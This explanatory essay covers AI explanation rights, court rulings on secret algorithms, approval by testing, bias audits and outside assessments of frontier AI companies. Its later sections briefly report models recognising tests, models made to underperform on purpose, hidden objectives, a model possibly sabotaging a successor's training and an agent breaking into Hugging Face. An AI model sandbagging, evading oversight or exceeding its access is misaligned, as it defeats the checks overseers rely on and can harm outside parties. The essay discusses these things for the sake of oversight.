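The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions a person makes with the help of an AI system. *Article 86*, which the AI Act Service Desk reproduces as amended in July 2026, lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision affects them significantly and they consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring. The organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, must provide the explanation. The Act calls this organisation the deployer.

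Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. The research programme AlgoSoc concludes that it matters only to people who cannot get an explanation under the GDPR. The GDPR already covers refusals by software alone. It also covers many refusals signed by a loan officer, because of the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the ruling treats a score as an automated decision in itself if a lender "draws strongly" on it. That leaves Article 86 to cover cases such as a loan officer treating the score as one consideration among several. In consumer lending it may add even less, because the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive entitles borrowers to an explanation of an automated credit assessment and to a human review.

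The Act also requires logs, which could provide evidence for such an explanation. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the logging duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The current dates for credit scoring are as follows.

| Article | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
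| 86 | The deployer explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |
| 12 | The system can record events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | The deployer keeps the logs under its control for at least six months, and tells people that it is using the system on them | 2 December 2027 |

Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, does not list the chapter containing Article 86 among the postponed parts, so Article 86 keeps its original date. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The wording supports two readings. A bank could argue that no credit model counts as high-risk yet, and an applicant could reply that Annex III already names credit scoring and that the legislators did not change the date of Article 86.

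The Act will cover systems already on the market or in use before the postponed date only if their design later changes significantly. The wording doesn't limit this exemption to the logging duties, so it may also remove the right to an explanation. The European Parliament and Council set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

Even when the logging duties apply, the logs may not be detailed enough to replay a decision. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires a system to record events that help people identify risks and monitor how it works. It specifies minimum log contents, such as the time of each use and the database searched, only for remote biometric identification. It does not explicitly require a credit model to log the input, the model version or the threshold.

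The six months are also short for a legal dispute, since more than five years passed between CK's first judgment and the Court of Justice's ruling. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* has a separate rule for banks and other financial institutions, which keep the logs with the records that financial law requires. Neither article gives the applicant a right to see the logs.

A log of the software may also omit what the human did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs and model versions is not enough when people and AI systems make decisions together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. Suppose the log shows that a score of 0.56 appeared at 10:02 and that a loan officer clicked "refuse" at 10:03. It doesn't show whether the officer weighed the score against the rest of the file or simply followed it.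 An explanation of the system's role is supposed to cover this, and the answer may also decide whether the GDPR applies instead. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* similarly warns about businesses that offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, when they need a record of who reviewed the output, what authority that person had and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

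Regulators can obtain more information than applicants can. Under Article 74, the authorities that enforce the Act can demand a high-risk system's documentation and test data, and its source code if other ways of checking have failed. Equality bodies and similar authorities can obtain documents through these regulators. For the systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office can order access and make companies preserve data under the Omnibus. Most of these systems are built by the same company or group as the underlying general-purpose model.

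### Who can test which claim

Under all three sets of rules, the applicant can test much less than a court or regulator can.

| Claim | The applicant | A court or authority |
|---|---|---|
| Origin: this model produced this score from this input | Cannot test it, because she has no right to the model | Can test it if the bank kept the input and the exact version |
| Correctness: the refusal follows the lending rule | Can check the facts about her if she has them, as she should under the GDPR | Can test it with the rule and the true facts |
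| The system: the model treats groups alike | Cannot test it from one decision | Can test it with enough other applicants' files |
| Reasons: these factors caused the refusal | Can notice a contradiction, as CK did | Can test it by changing the inputs, once the bank has disclosed how it chose the reasons |

The right-hand column shows what is possible, which may be far more than a court does in practice. A judge hearing one applicant's case has little reason to order a study of thousands of others. Even recalculating that applicant's score takes an expert, and the court in Vienna had to appoint one just to work out what information the agency must disclose.

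### Three US rulings on secret programs

When the government makes the decision, people in the United States can also invoke the constitutional right to due process. Three courts have considered how much access to a private company's program this right requires.

Houston's school district used a program called EVAAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. The software company SAS treated the program as a trade secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers* (2017), the district conceded that nobody could independently verify a teacher's score, but argued that the Constitution did not require that teachers be able to replicate it exactly.

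The federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial. Mistakes could come from wrong data or faulty code, and the scores depended on one another. The district had told teachers that correcting one person's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change every other score. To confirm her own score, a teacher would therefore have needed the program and the data behind everyone's scores. The judge did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. He reasoned that if a public body bases dismissals on an algorithm too secret for due process, the remedy is to stop using it that way. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that they could not verify.

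In the table's terms, the teachers succeeded on the claim of origin but failed on a claim about the system, that the method was too unreliable for any rational employer to use.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that judges could consider a risk score at sentencing even though the company that produced it would not reveal how it weighed the factors. The judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report from COMPAS, a program that rated his risk of reoffending as high. The court required that the score not determine the sentence and that the report carry written warnings. These include that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores describe groups and cannot identify a particular person as high-risk, and that some studies have questioned whether the program rates minority offenders too highly.

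The court reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and criminal record that COMPAS had used. But correct inputs don't guarantee a correct score. An applicant who confirms that she earns 30 and owes 12 may still face a hidden penalty for her postcode. The warnings don't show whether the score is correct either. A judge who reads that the method is secret and may be biased knows to give the score less weight, but not how much less. One of the Wisconsin justices complained that the court itself did not understand how COMPAS worked.

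In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court gave a murder defendant access to the source code of the DNA software used against him. Prosecutors had used TrueAllele, which estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person, to link Corey Pickett to a gun and a ski mask. The maker objected that the code was a trade secret and that one person would need about eight and a half years to read its 170,000 lines. The court required disclosure of the code and the records of testing, known bugs and changes, under an order that kept them confidential.

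The court did not accept the company's own validation studies as a substitute for independent review. It noted that experts who inspected the code of a similar program in New York had found an undisclosed function that dropped some of the data. A defendant must still show a particular need for the code, and a judge can weigh how specific the request is and whether a confidentiality order would protect the company.

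The cases don't formally conflict, because they concern different questions. In New Jersey, the prosecution had to establish that its evidence was scientifically reliable before a jury heard it. In Wisconsin, the score was one of several factors a judge could consider. Still, that distinction relies heavily on the judge's ability to discount a number the defence cannot examine. The New Jersey order shows that a court can protect a trade secret and still let the defence test the evidence.

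### Are reasons enough?

Many lawyers think that people need to know the reasons for a decision. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, argues that a mortgage applicant should know the most important factors so that she can check the facts, decide whether to appeal and improve her next application, but that she does not need to know how the model weighed every factor. A human loan officer could not tell her that either, because the officer may not know how much a view of the economy, or doubts about an applicant's second job, influenced the decision.

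The case of the applicant whose income the clerk mistyped supports this view. A replay or a cryptographic proof of origin would confirm that the formula gave 0.56, but that would not help her get a loan. If the letter listed "income: 30", she would see the mistake at once. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, similarly argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who do not know why a company decided against them cannot challenge the decision.

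But if nobody can test the reason a company gives, people have to take the company's word for it. CK knew something was wrong because the agency's information contradicted the refusal. If the agency had sent her a false account that fitted the refusal, she would have had no reason to suspect it. The Vienna court feared that any company could then give false information, making the right of access worthless. The risk grows if the bank asks a language model to explain its own decision, because Debevoise says the answer will almost certainly be inaccurate.

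The comparison with a human loan officer also supports the opposite conclusion, that the law should expect stronger evidence about a model's reasons than about a person's. The law accepts weak evidence of human reasons because nothing better exists. A lawyer can question the officer under oath, but nobody can put her back in the same state of mind and ask what she would have done if the debt had been 10. Anyone with access to a model can rerun it with that change in seconds.

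The two sides are arguing about different stages of a dispute. Reasons help the applicant decide whether to object, and if she does, evidence helps someone else decide whether she is right. The Court of Justice suggests telling people how different data would have changed the result, which is useful to the applicant and easy for a regulator to test. The US notice need only name the factor, so it is less useful to both.

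Access to the evidence still depends on someone pursuing the case, and few people will go to court over a contract for €10 a month. A regulator that wants honest explanations therefore has to pick some refusals at random and test the reasons itself, rather than wait for complaints.

### When the firm that must explain does not have the model

A bank that buys its credit scores from another company may owe an explanation that it cannot produce or check. Most of the cases and rules above involve the same split between who owes the explanation and who can produce or check it.

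| Decision | Who has to explain or defend it | Who has the model |
|---|---|---|
| US loan refusal based on a bought-in model | The lender | The supplier |
| CK's phone contract | Dun & Bradstreet | Dun & Bradstreet |
| Refusal under Article 86 of the AI Act | The bank that uses the system | Often the developer |
| Houston's teacher scores | The school district | SAS |
| The DNA evidence against Pickett | The prosecution | The maker of TrueAllele |

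In CK's case, the duty to explain the decision fell on the company with the formula because of the SCHUFA ruling. This is an improvement, but it can split the explanation between the credit agency and the bank. The agency can explain why an applicant scored 0.56, but only the bank can explain why that score was too low.

US law puts the whole duty on the lender. According to a 2022 law-firm commentary published by JD Supra, lenders who use someone else's model still have to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In practice, the supplier may send a list of reasons with each score, which the lender copies into its letter to the applicant. Unless the lender can run the model with changed inputs, it has to trust that the supplier's reasons are accurate, and the applicant has to rely on the lender's letter.

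Systems built from several companies' services make this worse. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) describes businesses that log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, the instructions, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds applied afterwards. The company that runs the model may also update it. By the time an applicant objects to a refusal, it may be impossible to tell which configuration produced it.

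The AI Act only partly solves this problem. Article 26 only requires the bank to keep logs under its control, so if a supplier holds the important records, the bank can comply and still be unable to give a reliable explanation under Article 86. Article 25 requires developers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their component suppliers about information and technical access, and the Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. But the bank may not be a party to those agreements.

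A bank can protect itself when it buys the system by requiring the supplier to attach a version number to every output, keep old versions for as long as a customer might sue, and rerun disputed cases on request. A supplier that will not let anyone see the model could provide a proof of origin instead. Without terms like these, a bank would be in the same position as Houston's school district, which had paid for scores it could not recalculate and so could not show a court that any of them was right.

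## Whether approval should rest on explanation or on testing

Someone has to decide whether a bank's model is fit to use before any refused applicant can complain about it, and people disagree about whether that decision should rest on explanation or testing. Some would not let a system diagnose patients or score borrowers until its workings can be explained. Others would accept good test results, as long as someone keeps monitoring the system afterwards.

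Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that approval should rest on testing. They agree that looking inside a model yields useful evidence, but consider it a fallacy to make that evidence the decisive condition for approval.

### The comparison with surgeons

A hospital hires a surgeon on the basis of her exams, her supervised practice and her licence for a particular kind of work, without knowing what happens in her brain when she decides where to cut. If her patients do badly, they can sue, and a board can revoke her licence. Konrad and colleagues want regulators to treat AI similarly, because requiring an explanation of its mechanism would hold it to a standard that human experts have never had to meet.

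Drugs are another precedent. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) point out that people have trusted paracetamol for decades, though nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. They attribute trust in drugs mostly to clinical trials and credible regulators.

Konrad and colleagues also argue that AI's performance varies too much from task to task for anyone to approve a model in general. They cite a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex management problem correctly. A regulator should therefore approve a model for a particular use. The same language model might be acceptable for drafting letters but not for diagnosis.

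This unevenness weakens the comparison with surgeons. An exam covers a small part of what a surgeon will face, but it works because people who pass can usually handle similar cases. AI systems can fail on cases that look almost identical to ones they handle well. Patil and Heinrichs describe a network that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign because of a few small black and white rectangles on it. A fault in a model also recurs at every hospital that uses it, whereas a surgeon's bad habits harm only her own patients. The comparison is still a good argument against requiring a full explanation, but these differences imply that AI needs more testing than a surgeon does.

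### The 53-point gap

Konrad and colleagues' most striking evidence comes from Basu and colleagues' 2026 study of a language model in a clinical setting. Researchers could detect information about hazards in the model's internal activity 53 percentage points more reliably than the model acted on it in its answers. Methods that intervened on the model's internals could not correct the errors.

A hospital that approved this model because its internals registered the hazards would have made a mistake, since doctors see only its answers. Testing the model on known hazards would reveal that it missed many of them. But inspection is still useful, because testing would not show that the model already had the information it needed, and a developer would want to know that before paying for more medical training data.

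### Verification Coverage

Konrad and colleagues propose that organisations report a six-part profile, called Verification Coverage, for each use of an AI system. Each part scores 1 if it is present and well enough documented, and 0 otherwise. The table applies the profile to a bank that lets the loan formula decide personal loans without a loan officer.

| Component | Question | The bank's evidence | Score |
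|---|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the real use is within the approved use? | 98% of applications were for personal loans, as approved | 1 |
| Verifier strength | Can anyone check the outputs? | An auditor can recalculate every score, and tested the formula on past loans | 1 |
| Monitoring maturity | Would anyone notice if performance got worse? | Nobody has looked at repayments since the launch | 0 |
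| Accountability clarity | Who is responsible? | The bank, through a named head of lending | 1 |
| Contestability | Can people get reasons and appeal? | Yes, and the bank records how long appeals take and how they end | 1 |
| Revocation readiness | What would make the bank stop? | It has set no limit and given nobody the job | 0 |

The overall result is the lowest of the six scores:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆) = 0

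An average would give the bank 4/6, or 0.67, which looks fairly good. Under the minimum rule, the bank may not use the formula this way, and no amount of extra testing or explanation can make up for the two zeros.

One procedure could fix both problems. Suppose the bank expects 5% of its loans to default, or about 30 in every 600. It could require the head of lending to suspend automatic decisions if 46 or more loans in a batch of 600 default. If the true default rate is 5%, that would happen by chance in fewer than one batch in 200.

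Konrad and colleagues also rated how well existing rules in five fields cover the six components. They call the ratings illustrative.

| Field | Domain | Verifier | Monitoring | Accountability | Contestability | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | High | High | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Credit | High | Medium | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Employment | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
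| Autonomous systems and infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Criminal justice | Medium | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |

Every row has at least one "low". If that counts as a zero, an organisation that did only what the rules in its field require would fail in all five fields. A regulator that adopted the minimum rule now would have to halt many systems already in use or accept thin evidence. For now, the profile is therefore more useful for finding what to fix next than for deciding what to license.

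In some fields, nobody may be able to check an AI's outputs. Konrad and colleagues accept that such uses would fail. The AI could still advise a named person who makes the decision.

### Validity and explainability as separate axes

*Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) made a similar case before Konrad and colleagues did. It argues that regulators should put more weight on validation, which means establishing that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. It sorts systems along two axes.

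| | Explainable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | A simple regression model for managing stock | A deep-learning diagnostic tool with dependable results |
| **Not valid, or not yet** | A readable model with too little testing behind it, suitable for a supervised trial | A credit-scoring system that penalises some groups because of biased data |

They prefer an opaque system that works to an understandable one that might not, especially where explaining the opaque system would cost a lot or reduce its accuracy. They also warn of a "halo effect", in which people trust a misleading explanation and follow the advice without checking it. But they don't want developers to use validation as an excuse for secrecy, and would require them to invest in explanation where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant.

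A regulator using the table has to know which row a system belongs in, and that can depend on where people use it. Suppose a tool finds 95% of tumours in images from one make of scanner and 45% in images from another. If nine-tenths of the tumours in the test are in images from the first make, the tool finds 90% overall and looks valid. At a hospital that owns only the second make, it would miss more than half the tumours. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel leave open how far anyone can assess validity in systems that change.

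### Predictions that a doctor can check

Patil and Heinrichs propose testing a system on the patient being diagnosed, as a complement to explanation for systems too complex to explain. A network that predicts Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan would also predict the patient's age and sex, which the doctor already knows. All three predictions come from the same internal summary of the scan, so a wrong age or sex is a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

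Suppose 5% of scans are so distorted that the diagnosis is worthless. On good scans, the network gets the sex right 95% of the time and the age right to within five years 90% of the time. On distorted scans, those figures fall to 50% and 20%. If the two kinds of error are otherwise unrelated, there is an 81% chance that a scan is distorted when both predictions are wrong, and a chance below 1% when both are right.

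Checking the predicted age and sex helps verify the diagnosis only because distortion spoils all the predictions together. Patil and Heinrichs say that if the predictions are somewhat independent, they are unlikely to all be wrong at once. That is true, but if they were completely independent, a correct age would not be evidence that the diagnosis was correct. A network could also get age and sex right while diagnosing Alzheimer's from some quirk of the hospital where most of the sick patients had their scans.

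Patil and Heinrichs offer a partial answer to such quirks. Developers can have the network also predict something it should not be able to, such as which hospital made the scan, and check that it does no better than chance. But someone must first suspect that the hospital affects the network's output. Patil and Heinrichs concede that nobody knows in general which extra predictions to choose, and that badly chosen ones could reduce accuracy or turn the idea into a gimmick. The method can reveal some problems, but it can't reliably show that a diagnosis is sound.

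### What testing misses

Babic and colleagues imagine a fully transparent and otherwise fair program for allocating donor organs that cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. They use it to show that people can understand a system and still not trust it. The program also has a fault that testing would miss, though anyone who read the rule would see it immediately. If 1 patient in 200 drives such a car, a study of 10,000 patients would include about 50 of them. If half of the other patients get an organ, about 22 or 23 of the 50 would get one instead of 25, a difference far too small to notice.

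Most modern models are not as easy to read as some simpler ones. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* describes a 2022 panel at which the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez compared a partial view of a complex model to a snapshot of a patch of ground, which may look flat but be part of a mountain. Inspecting a complex model can therefore miss faults for much the same reason that testing can.

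Tests have a further problem if the model can recognise them. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, it would rate the test transcript as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Other researchers have prompted or trained models to deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Konrad and colleagues grant that inspection is probably the most direct way to detect a hidden objective, and they would require it where no other evidence is reliable.

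Approval also doesn't help someone whose own case went wrong. Testing the loan formula would not have caught the clerk who typed 30 instead of 36. Konrad and colleagues allow for this by including reasons and appeals in contestability, so their regime still requires explanations of a model's decisions, though not of the model itself.

Babic and colleagues distinguish the reason that moved someone to act from a reason that justifies the act, and argue that a reliable and justifiable model needs only the second kind. They compare this to an appeals court, which examines whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not look for the judge's true motives. A justifying reason may satisfy a patient who wants to know whether a treatment is right for him, but it would not satisfy an applicant who suspects discrimination, because a bank can often find a respectable justification for a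 refusal it made on other grounds.

### How the United States approves medical AI

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already authorises medical AI for stated uses without requiring a full account of how the model works. Explanation matters more for software that advises doctors. Under FDA guidance, such software falls outside device regulation, and so needs no approval, if it meets several conditions. One is that doctors can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

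The devices that do need approval have often had less testing than the comparison with drugs suggests. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers every AI device that the FDA cleared from September 1995 to July 2023. For most of them, neither the clearance summary nor a peer-reviewed article gave the design or timing of a study. When one did, the evidence usually came from records of past patients.

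Testing software on old records can show how well it reads a scan, but not what doctors and nurses do with the result. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (2024) warns that performance statistics can miss this. It cites a study of how software for detecting diabetic eye disease affected patients and nurses' decisions at clinics in Thailand.

Evidence from after approval is even scarcer. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 692 AI devices, which found a prospective study for post-market surveillance in the documents of only 62 (9.0%). These studies are planned in advance to track a device's results in new patients. The true share could be higher, because some manufacturers may have done such a study without reporting it in those documents. But a hospital that wants to know whether a device still works has to rely on what the manufacturer discloses.

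The known harms from AI medical devices look modest. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found that adverse events had been reported for 5.2% of the devices and that 5.8% had been recalled, both lower rates than for comparable devices without AI. The devices may be safe, or people may not be noticing the failures. Manufacturers have to report serious injuries and malfunctions, but a doctor who accepts a wrong "no tumour" result may not discover the error for years, and may never connect it with the software.

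The FDA's 2025 draft guidance, which *From Bench to Bedside* quotes, says that manufacturers "should have" a plan for monitoring performance after release, but draft guidance is not binding. Until monitoring becomes routine, medical AI lacks the kind of oversight used to identify surgeons whose patients keep doing badly.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 applies the testing approach to hiring. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

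The audit compares groups by sex and by race or ethnicity. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scores 0.30 can publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

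For tools that score candidates, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a large difference among the top scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.25.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.80. Some of the audits were hardly tests. An auditor may use invented data when there is too little real data, and in one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

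Missing data was a bigger problem, because 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected s of the a applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

In the example above, 50 unrecorded applicants would put the women's rate anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150, giving an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.20 against the men's rate of 0.50. On this basis, the true ratio could be below 0.80 for 70% of the published ratios. This makes the extreme assumption that all the unrecorded applicants belong to one group. If they resemble the recorded applicants instead, the share falls to 28%.

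Gerchick and colleagues found published audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report says that over 98% use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening. The rest may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgment. A company that gives the score the same weight as other factors is therefore exempt. *Null Compliance* takes its name from this uncertainty, since an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or in breach.

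Honest employers also have a reason not to publish audits. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes researchers who suggest that lawyers may advise companies to ignore the law, because a published audit showing discrimination could attract lawsuits.

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 up to June 2025 "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one violation, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. When the staff tested the city's complaints line, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

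DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised closer reviews of audits and demonstrations of the tools. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells such audits, DCWP declined to study why so few people complain, to look for violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the Comptroller's findings. The first two refusals matter most, because a rejected candidate usually cannot tell that a tool was biased and so has nothing to report.

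The department has since become more aggressive. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research division for complex investigations. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day could persuade more employers to publish audits, but the law would still let them use a tool regardless of what its audit found.

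## How outside assessors check frontier AI companies

Outsiders who assess frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, face harder questions than an auditor who compares selection rates under New York City's hiring law. They may have to judge, for example, whether a company's models could act against its wishes or how much the models are speeding up its research. Much of the evidence concerns models that only the company's staff can use. Assessors depend on the company for access to that evidence, and often for permission to publish it.

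### What METR received from Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit, studies whether AI companies are on course to lose control of their models. Between September and November 2026 it published several assessments of Anthropic, and its access varied greatly.

| Subject and date | What METR received | What METR tested itself | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview | A few tasks, during ten working days of access | Could review and edit it |
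| The misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, 20 October | The internal version of the report | Nothing | Could veto or redact it |
| The speed of Anthropic's research, 5 November | Internal data and about 15 interviews over eleven weeks | The trend in Anthropic's scores, but not the unreleased models | Could redact non-public information |

In the September assessment, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's own information about the model. For the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report on the dangers it sees in its models. They could judge whether the report's argument made sense but could not independently check its facts. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change any conclusions after the company read the draft.

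Anthropic then promised a METR team "employee-like access" and gave up the veto in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), though it can still require narrow redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's other evaluators, such as SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

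Anthropic announced these terms nine weeks into the eleven-week November assessment, so the assessment is only a partial test of them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR received more access than it expected, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance.

### How METR estimated the speed-up

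METR looked at benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and Anthropic's use of AI to estimate how much faster the company was improving its models and how much of the change was due to AI. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The main measurement used an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

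The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

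METR's headline figure of "around twice" is therefore a judgement, informed by the index and by evidence that readers cannot see. Brinsa reports that most, but not all, of the team agreed on it. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR's estimate of AI's contribution is even less certain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this figure little weight. A researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

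METR could redo the calculations under different assumptions and ask staff what the numbers meant. But it had to trust Anthropic's scores for the unreleased models, because it could not rerun the tests.

### What readers of the assessment can confirm

Readers can confirm much less than METR could. According to a note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions. It also had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

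Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different figure from the same documents. This makes the redactions matter more, because readers cannot examine the evidence themselves and can only decide whether to trust METR.

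Outside assessments don't always leave out this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without permission. Apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The November case may be unusually bad, because the speed of a company's research is probably a more valuable secret than its safeguards. Research speed is also the subject on which the public has the fewest other sources.

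### A true sentence that understated the speed-up

METR found a problem in the August risk report that outside readers could not, because it had access to the private version. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above two.

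METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording would have passed a mechanical check, since 1.97 is below 2, and only someone who had seen the number could object that the wording gave the wrong impression.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the company might already have crossed the threshold by then. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold,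 based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The timing does not prove that the review caused the change.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups that will work inside the company, each on a limited task. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the groups as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

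- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. OpenAI also has a preliminary agreement with METR for a test of its monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.
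- Goodfire will study the internals of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the assessors' access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. Transluce takes no payment, will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read models' raw chains of thought. It has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information, and it may not publish results about internal-only models.

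That last restriction hides what may be the most important results. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. For example, a model might sabotage the training of its successor. In another case, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo says that tests of finished models could not have caught this problem because it arose much earlier in development.

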